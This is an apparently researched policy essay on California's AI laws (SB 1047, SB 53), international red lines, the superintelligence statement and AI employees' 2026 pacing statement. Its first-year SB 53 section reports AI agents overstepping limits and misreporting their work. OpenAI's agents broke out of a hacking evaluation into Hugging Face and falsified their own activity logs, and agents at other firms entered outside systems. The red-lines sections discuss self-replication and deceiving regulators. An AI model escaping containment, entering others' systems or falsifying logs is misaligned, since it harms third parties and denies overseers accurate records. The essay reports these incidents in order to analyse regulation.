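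Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. He said smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His objection to covering only the largest models is a sound criticism of computing thresholds, but it supports a law that covers more developers, whereas Li, Ng and LeCun had complained that SB 1047 already went too far.

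Newsom then asked Li to lead an expert working group with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which took "trust but verify" as its motto. The report recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and tests, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and that the state collect incident reports.

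Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explain the reasoning behind this approach. AI changes so fast that an early law may lock in the wrong rules, while a late one may leave people unprotected. A state can avoid both problems by first requiring companies to produce evidence about the risks, then using that evidence to write rules. Buhl and colleagues similarly suggest that regulators learn from safety cases before they set any standards.

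*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a July 2025 press release, announced that Wiener had rewritten a narrower bill, SB 53, to follow the working group's recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. By then the industry had won further concessions, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Li had helped defeat the first bill and then co-led the working group, so she had evidently objected to particular duties rather than to regulation as such.

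### The two texts compared

Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with that of SB 53, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing cost | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
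| Testing | Developer must test before release and may not release at unreasonable risk | Developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments; no rule against release |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but developer must disclose how far outsiders took part in its assessments |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and all copies it controls | No duty |
| Published framework | Safety protocol, with redactions; full text to the attorney general on request | Safety framework, with redactions; developer must follow it |
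| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; damages, and penalties of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for repeat violations | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents |

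SB 53 kept three of the measures that Bengio and his co-authors proposed in *Science*: published safety frameworks and weaker forms of incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It dropped yearly audits, the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model. SB 53 is more specific than its predecessor about AI that companies use internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

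The frameworks are the most important surviving provision, because the attorney general can now sue a large developer that breaks its own if-then commitments. But the law sets no minimum standard for these commitments, and a company may weaken them if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points.

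The penalties also fell sharply. Under SB 1047, a developer that used $1 billion of computing power to train a model could have faced a $100 million penalty for a first violation that harmed people or property. SB 53 limits the penalty to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company subject to it. A fine that small can embarrass a company but will not change its decisions. The revenue rule also means that a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing yet to sell is exempt from most of the duties, including the safety framework.

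SB 53 also left out SB 1047's expert board. Under SB 1047, an agency could have changed the thresholds by regulation with the board's approval. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions once a year, and the legislature has to pass them. California dropped the part of SB 1047 that came closest to the *Science* paper's central recommendation, which was for regulators with expertise and the authority to act quickly.

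Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for having "no systematic way to verify compliance". The state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to the advocacy group, even Newsom said that the law "does a little, not enough". Researchers had supported a possible remedy in another Californian bill, SB 813, under which independent organisations would certify that developers met safety standards. In a letter, Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Lessig, Gillian Hadfield and others called SB 813 the "most responsive, well-designed model yet".

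### The right to warn

A state with no auditors inside a company depends heavily on the company's employees. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made this argument on 4 June 2024 in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed. The signatories wrote that companies knew far more about their systems' risks than they had to disclose, and that broad confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws helped little, because they mostly protect people who report a crime, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

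The letter asked companies to promise not to forbid or punish criticism of them over risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It also asked them to promise to support a culture of open criticism and not to retaliate against employees who went public after other channels had failed.

SB 1047 would have protected employees who told the attorney general or the labour commissioner about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer was breaking no law. SB 53 also protects reports about legal conduct but is stricter about which dangers qualify. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and arise from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates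 to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments restricted these protections to staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A programmer outside this group who noticed falsified test results would have to rely on California's general labour law, which still protects people who report violations. SB 53 also omits the letter's most contentious request, protection for people who go to the press. Even so, this is the clearest case in California of a request by AI researchers becoming law, although it covers far fewer people than the signatories wanted.

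### SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 faced its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation. On 10 August an official from the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack had caused neither. The law also did not cover the incidents that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed, in which their agents had entered other organisations' systems.

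SB 53 also requires a developer to report a model that deceives it in order to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law exempts deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking, and the agents falsified parts of their own activity logs. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the exemption did not apply, though the state would still have had to show the increased risk of catastrophe.

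Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. Its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. This probably describes what happened, and OpenAI would then have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general. The bill is less likely to have prevented the attack. Its ban on unreasonable risk did not apply to "reasonable evaluation", which is what OpenAI was doing. The duty to secure models before training would have applied, and a yearly audit might have found weaknesses in how OpenAI isolated its tests, but it could also have missed a flaw nobody knew about.

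Mandatory audits would have made more difference after the incident. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate, but limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities weeks earlier. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. An auditor under SB 1047 would have had a legal right to see unredacted material. This was a poor first result for SB 53, which was intended to give the state evidence about risks, because the public learned about the largest incident of the year only from what OpenAI chose to disclose. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

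A spokesperson for the emergency office replied that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That position is reasonable for a stolen laptop, but it is harder to defend when a model has broken out of its test environment and attacked another company. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have since called for a stronger SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack, and in November the state sued OpenAI, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

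SB 53 has had more influence as a model for other states. Newsom called it a blueprint when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier models that also rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

California's legislators are already trying to go further, and on 7 December 2026 they introduced several bills for the coming year. In *RTFB*, a commentary on two of them, Mowshowitz (2026) supports AB 1, Bauer-Kahan's bill to strengthen SB 53, because it would bring the law "closer to what it should have been in the first place". The more aggressive SB 27 would limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development and make them wait before using a new model for that work. A third bill, SB 11, would impose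 an outright moratorium, which the pause letter had called for in 2023.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could pass a law that overrides, or pre-empts, state rules on AI, and both California bills yield to any such law. SB 53 also lets a company meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state accepts that rule as strict enough. It pre-empts newer city and county rules on catastrophic AI risk within California.

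Congress has so far not pre-empted state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Such an order does not itself repeal a state law, and the privacy group EPIC, which has contested each federal attempt since then, argues that no president or agency can repeal one (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 29 November 2026).

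The most detailed proposal in Congress is a June 2026 draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would pre-empt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would in return require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, but House Democrats rejected it within hours.

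This draft presents researchers who supported SB 1047 with a trade-off. It would restore the outside audits that California dropped and apply them nationally, but it would also stop states from passing stricter rules such as AB 1 while the technology changes quickly. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the November 2026 midterm elections could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. The United States currently has no comprehensive federal AI law.

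### How evidence reaches regulators

Researchers can also submit evidence to federal agencies, which must usually invite public comments before issuing a rule. Many critics fear "information capture", in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material that only the companies can produce. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this idea on 2,664 comments about 40 federal proposals and requests for information on AI. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked the method against hand-labelled comments.

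In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Just 38 organisations, including universities and civil society groups as well as businesses, made 55% of all self-citations.

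Academic researchers are therefore supplying the kind of evidence that officials say they want, but whether it changes any rules is much less clear. Tran and her co-authors could not measure its effect, partly because many of the proposals never led to a regulation. They cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. They also left out comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and did not examine why a commenter cited a source.

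Companies have other ways to influence policy, such as lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress. In California, the researchers' letters were public, and the changes to SB 53 came after industry lobbying. A count of citations would not measure that kind of influence, so the study weakens the claim that companies capture regulators through public comments but provides little evidence about capture by other routes.

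## Calls for international red lines and a ban on superintelligence

California's law applies to developers that do business in the state. It can't bind a Chinese laboratory that stays out of the American market, or give that laboratory confidence that its American rivals are being careful. Since 2023 researchers have also asked for rules that would bind developers everywhere. They usually ask for red lines, which are behaviours or uses of AI that governments agree to forbid in all circumstances. In October 2025 many of them went further and asked for a prohibition on superintelligence.

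### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The most detailed requests came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, convened the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The joint text appears in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). Its 19 signatories asked governments to require registration of anyone creating, selling or using a model above a capability threshold, including open-source copies and modified versions. They also wanted red lines and a duty to shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. A developer that holds every copy can do this, but it is hardly feasible once thousands of people have downloaded the model.

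The Ditchley text didn't say what the red lines were. The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, named five. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction;
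- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

Hinton signed, as did the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines. An international audit would check each country's regulations, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets.

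The Beijing red line on cyberattacks covers what a system is able to do, even if it never does it. By that wording, developers have probably crossed it already. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking and still released it, with safeguards. No government was enforcing the red line, so nobody had the authority to decide whether OpenAI had crossed it.

The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the September 2024 IDAIS meeting in Venice, asks each state to develop an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents, and proposes an international body to bring these authorities together. The body would first ensure that every state had a minimum set of safety measures, such as model registration, and might later verify how states enforced their rules. Developers of the most capable models would submit safety cases to their national authority, and states could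 require independent experts to approve a case before any further training.

The Venice statement also added early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below them would need only limited testing. The thresholds help with a weakness that Barnett's analysis found in automatic triggers, which can take effect too late. Somebody still has to judge how far below the red line to set them.

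By the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists said AI systems were already deceiving people. They asked for red lines that outsiders could verify, and for systems designed to be safe from the start rather than fitted with safeguards afterwards. According to *World AI Conference Recap*, the signing took place on the sidelines of China's main AI conference, where the Chinese government proposed a global AI cooperation organisation but left its details and timetable vague.

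The four texts show that leading Chinese and American researchers can describe the danger in the same terms and agree on quite specific remedies. They are weaker evidence of what researchers in either country think in general, since most participants came because they were already worried.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched on 22 September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, urges governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Some signatories work for companies that such an agreement would restrict, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

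The organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and the think tank The Future Society, offer examples of possible red lines but do not endorse any. These include bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on AI systems that people could not immediately shut down after losing control of them. The organisers leave the definitions to "scientific-diplomatic dialogues".

The call was less precise than the Beijing text, which several of the same people had signed 18 months earlier. This made it easier to sign, as brevity had for the extinction statement. A former minister can agree that red lines should exist without having a view on when an AI agent may copy itself. States may also be more willing to keep rules negotiated by their own diplomats than a list drawn up by scientists. But the call left governments just over 15 months to agree on the specific rules, which was the hardest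 part.

The campaign has since held six workshops in five countries, where participants repeatedly identified the same six areas: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) covers largely the same areas and adds critical infrastructure and human rights. This is real progress in deciding what to negotiate, but much work remains to turn these subjects into rules.

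The organisers also say that companies' safety frameworks have begun to implement red lines, but that most of those lines are conditional. At a 2024 international summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A true red line has no such exception, but under this promise a company can carry on if it considers its own safeguards adequate, as OpenAI did with Astra.

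### What makes a red line verifiable

Inspectors can enforce a red line only if they can agree whether a system has crossed it. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, suggests defining a red line by setting two boundaries, one for clearly acceptable behaviour and one for clearly unacceptable behaviour. Experts would work through cases to narrow the grey area between them.

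It is unclear whether many actions would break the Beijing rule against power-seeking. An agent that asks for more memory to finish a calculation has gained some power, and so has a chatbot that argues persuasively. The essay offers a narrower definition, which covers only actions that give the system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", but people will disagree about what is substantial.

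Self-replication is easier because it consists of identifiable actions. The system has to find its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copy them to another machine and run them there. These steps can leave records that an inspector could check.

Suppose an AI agent maintains a hospital's computers. It would clearly be acceptable for the agent to install a second copy of itself on a backup server when an engineer tells it to, and clearly unacceptable for it to copy itself to a rented server abroad without approval. The grey area might include the agent starting a second copy inside the hospital on a busy night because the first is overloaded, under a general instruction to keep everything running. Negotiators could settle this with a rule clear enough to test, such as requiring a named person to approve each new copy or letting people approve a fixed number in advance.

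A clear definition lets inspectors recognize a violation, but red lines are meant to prevent violations. The essay therefore argues that developers should have to prove in advance that a system will not cross the line, and says that for many current language models, "probably they cannot". The models' inner workings are too opaque for such a proof. The models also learn by imitating people, who try to preserve themselves, so a successful analysis might well show that a model would cross the line.

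Ordinary testing is not enough, because people search deliberately for inputs that defeat a safeguard. If one prompt in a million makes an agent copy itself, a test of 100,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. An attacker who searches systematically may find that prompt within days. The essay argues that the level of safety that people need should set the standard, whether or not developers can yet meet it, and accepts that they might have to abandon current designs. Nuclear regulators likewise require a very low probability of failure from a company that hasn't yet worked out how to achieve it. The position is consistent, but governments that adopted such a standard today would be prohibiting most current models, and few of the call's signatories have explicitly asked for that.

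The Beijing rule also covers self-improvement, which is much harder to verify because no single event marks when an AI system has improved itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* predicts many small gains in models, tools and the software that connects them, and finds no consensus on which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. The rule also permits improvement with human approval and assistance. A company that uses its models to design their successors has given its approval, so the form of self-improvement that worried researchers most in 2026 may not have broken the rule.

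### The deadline at the end of 2026

Governments will almost certainly miss the call's deadline of having rules in operation by the end of 2026. Under the organisers' own timetable, states would only have been starting to negotiate by then, with either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing states to launch them.

The closest equivalent to that joint statement came on 21 September 2026, after AI agents had broken into several real computer systems during tests. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses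 a capability threshold. Exploring an institution would not commit any country to negotiate, and neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories. In October 2026, another group of researchers proposed a body in a letter on containing AI systems that can hack.

Three days later, organisers of the red lines call made a narrower request. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) refers to the deadline but focuses on recursive self-improvement (RSI). It asks governments to limit RSI "until it can be done safely", on the grounds that AI already advances faster than institutions can respond and self-improvement would widen the gap. Companies currently set, measure and judge their own limits. The signatories want governments to turn these into a common threshold verified by independent experts, which would at least close the loophole that lets companies approve their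 own research.

They also asked for an independent authority with power over models that companies use only internally, auditors who choose what to test and can publish their findings, rapid reporting of serious incidents, and shutdown mechanisms for a crisis. The demand about auditors reflects the limits OpenAI had put on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed, far fewer than had signed the red lines call. The request to limit self-improvement is more useful than a general demand for red lines because it names one activity and a handful of companies, but it gives no figure for the threshold.

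The UN's leadership has supported similar ideas. Its human rights chief, Volker Türk, has urged companies to limit AI self-improvement, and in September Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". At the UN meetings that month, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

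At the close of that summit, in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked states to begin discussing a multilateral framework for AI risks. He warned of "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. He wanted the framework within a year, along with independent and credible oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That would move the target from the end of 2026 to about November 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep pressing states for the framework.

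### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, a month after the red lines call, the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". This would forbid a whole class of system, whereas a red line forbids particular behaviour and leaves developers free to build any system that avoids it.

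Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, along with people with opposing politics, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who held senior posts under Presidents Obama and Biden. The statement is almost as short as the 2023 extinction statement, but it proposes a remedy. The head of a company that says it is building superintelligence could not easily sign it and continue that work.

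Russell denied that this was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He saw it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that, according to its developers, might cause human extinction. This reading has merit, since companies must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and that requirement is not usually called a ban on medicine. Russell had taken the same position at Ditchley in 2023, saying that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems".

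The comparison with drugs does not extend to development. A drug company may make an unapproved medicine and test it on animals and then on volunteers, and the regulator relies on those tests. The superintelligence statement would prohibit development itself, so the evidence would have to come from theory or from weaker systems. Cohen and his co-authors accepted the same consequence for long-term planning agents. Nobody can say how long producing such evidence would take. Yi Zeng, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who has signed most of the calls since 2023, says there is neither scientific evidence nor a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). If he is right, the safety requirement would work as a ban until that changes.

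Public support is not a safety measure either. Voters might refuse a system even if engineers proved it controllable, perhaps because they do not want machines to take their jobs. That could be a legitimate decision, but it is a political choice about what kind of future they want. Russell's description therefore fits the condition about scientific consensus much better than the one about public support.

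### Who would certify a consensus

The statement does not specify who would decide whether its conditions had been met. The UN's scientific panel on AI warned in September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). The panel could report on what researchers believe, but it has no power to lift a prohibition, and governments could ignore its report.

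Governments could check for a consensus on safety by polling researchers directly. The 2023 AI Impacts survey showed that there was none at the time. The result of a new poll would depend heavily on who was included. Experts who know little about safety research seem to worry less, so polling everyone who publishes on AI might lead governments to lift the prohibition sooner than polling only safety specialists would. Many people in both groups work for companies that would profit if it were lifted.

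The Venice text has a more workable procedure. It defines a safety case as a quantitative analysis "that would convince the scientific community", but leaves approval to national authorities and independent experts. They would judge the evidence for a particular system, as a drug regulator does, without having to measure opinion across a profession. A government could write this procedure into law, and a developer could challenge the decision in court.

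Public support is easier to measure, but the results of the polls that Hendrix compared varied widely, partly with the wording of the question. All of the polls surveyed only Americans, while a superintelligence would affect everyone. A vote in an elected legislature would be a more familiar test, but it would settle the matter for only one country.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would also pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

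*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published in the magazine Reason in November 2026, objected that the precursor definitions cover systems people already use. Some overreach is hard to avoid. A law that applied only to finished superintelligence would come too late to prevent it, so a preventive law has to forbid something less capable. But many of the abilities that might lead to superintelligence come in degrees. Today's models already help write the software for their successors, so a definition that mentions this ability without setting a threshold will include them.

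The bill could include capability thresholds, as the Venice text does, and have an expert agency adjust them. As it stands, the bill goes well beyond the 2025 statement, whose signatories wanted to keep useful AI tools, so a researcher could consistently support the statement and oppose the bill.

Casar seems to have moved towards a narrower goal. In November 2026 he called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, which is close to what AI Safety Connect had asked for. Such a ban would not affect existing products, but legislators would have to distinguish self-improvement from ordinary programming help. California's SB 27 avoids the need for this distinction by limiting computing power for AI research, which is easier to measure but would also restrict harmless research.

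### Verification, rivalry and lost benefits

The strongest practical objection to an international agreement is that countries could not check each other's compliance. A foreign government cannot read a company's logs as an inspector inside the company can. The organisers of the red lines call reply that states have solved such problems before, and list arms treaties from the Cold War onwards. The treaties on their list provide evidence for both sides. International inspectors oversaw the destruction of every stockpile declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after signing it.

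For AI, the Venice scientists proposed independent audits, software that records what developers do, and mechanisms built into AI chips. These might let a state show, without revealing its secrets, that it had declared its large training runs. In September 2026 the Future of Life Institute's policy director was still asking governments to invest in the hardware, as a step towards a deal that included China and the United States (Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*). The technology is evidently not ready, and even when it is, it will be better at counting chips than at observing behaviour. A limit on computing power is therefore easier to check than a ban on self-replication, which is fairly easy to define but hard to detect from abroad. However, computing power is a much weaker guide to what a system might do.

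Rivalry between states could block an agreement even if verification worked. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, reports that in September 2026 President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. China's public position is more favourable. MIRI quotes Premier Li Qiang calling in 2025 for a global governance framework "as soon as possible", and Dong notes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that President Xi Jinping described AI in July 2026 as a driver of "shared prosperity and common security". Such speeches are easy to make, and neither commits China to a limit on its laboratories.

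The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. This shows that rivals can agree on a red line, but this one was easy because neither government wanted to give AI that control anyway. A limit on AI self-improvement would require both to give up something they may think will decide the contest between them.

In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels finds hope in the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West began meeting in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. He credits them with influencing several arms control treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which came six years after the first conference. On the same schedule, the 2023 Ditchley meeting would lead to a treaty in 2029. That would be late for people who expect superintelligence within a few years. The Cuban missile crisis had also badly frightened the American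 and Soviet governments shortly before the test ban.

A group of countries could start without the United States or China by controlling access to their own markets. The Beijing statement proposed this in 2024, and Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call include the heads of the European Commission and of several rich countries, whose customers matter to any AI company. This is the most promising of the replies because, unlike the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva, it does not depend on either superpower's consent. However, it would affect only companies that want to sell something abroad, so a laboratory that used a dangerous model only for its own research would lose nothing.

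The remaining objection is that a prohibition would delay cures and other discoveries that superintelligence might make. Aguirre replies that people can build "controllable AI tools" that cure diseases and advance science without superintelligence. This is partly true, because existing models would still be useful under a ban. But some of the benefit probably comes from general ability, and nobody knows how far narrower tools would fall short. A delay of a few years seems reasonable if it avoids even a small risk of extinction. An open-ended prohibition is harder to justify on the same grounds, unless governments also fund research that could allow them to lift it.

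A joint declaration on AI safety in November 2026 calls reliable AI an "unprecedented" source of progress and says it should be widely available (Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026)). At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed regional pools of AI chips for countries that have few. An agreement to freeze AI development at its present stage would preserve the lead of the countries with the best models. Poorer countries are therefore likely to want access to computing power as part of any deal, and granting it would give inspectors more places to check.

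## The July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies

Only some of the people who called for red lines worked at companies that such rules would bind. On 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of those companies published their own request, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 had signed it by the next day. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines, along with Amodei and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

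The signatories were a small minority of their companies' staff. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the first evening. These percentages use staff totals from LinkedIn, which presumably include many people who do no research. Mowshowitz noted that the share was much higher among the biggest names, and that Elon Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing. The statement is therefore good evidence that research leaders are concerned, but it provides little evidence of what most employees think.

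### The request

The signatories ask the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing "automated AI development", meaning AI that does AI research. They write that society "may need the option to buy time", but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. They do not say how fast is too fast, who would decide, or when.

The 2023 pause letter called for a halt at a time when no authority could check whether companies had stopped. The employees asked for the means of checking first. This made their statement easier to sign, since a person can want the ability to slow AI down without believing it is time to use it.

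The statement does not list the tools. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as influencing when AI above a given level of capability is developed within a jurisdiction. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the statement, would start with more openness inside the United States about training runs, the internal use of models and the speed of progress. Wolfe also wants governments to build the capacity to verify an international agreement, because openness alone would not stop a race between countries.

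The US government could already delay model releases in practice. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Fortune reported that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting some frontier models and allowing the release of others, with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. But these measures only controlled release. A company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, which is what worried the employees.

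### Why no company slows down alone

The employees wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". To illustrate this pressure with invented numbers, suppose companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. Higher numbers are better for the company.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
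| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both companies prefer slowing together (3 each) to racing each other (1 each). But if B slows, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by slowing. A therefore races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so they end up with 1 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither company is greedy or ignorant of the danger.

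If a public authority fines a racing company 2 points, the payoff of racing falls from 4 to 2 against a cautious rival and from 1 to −1 against another racer, so slowing becomes the better choice in both cases. The authority must catch more than half of all violations for this fine to work. If it catches only 40%, the expected fine is 0.8 points, which is less than the 1 point a company gains by racing, so both companies race again. A law without reliable monitoring would therefore achieve little, and so would a fine as small as the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53.

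The problem is easier if the companies believe a race could destroy them too. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2, because the winner would share in any disaster. Each company then prefers to slow down if it is confident the other will, so trustworthy evidence about the rival could be enough without any fine. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, seems to have had something like this in mind. He signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and he wanted companies to start designing those mechanisms before the government got involved.

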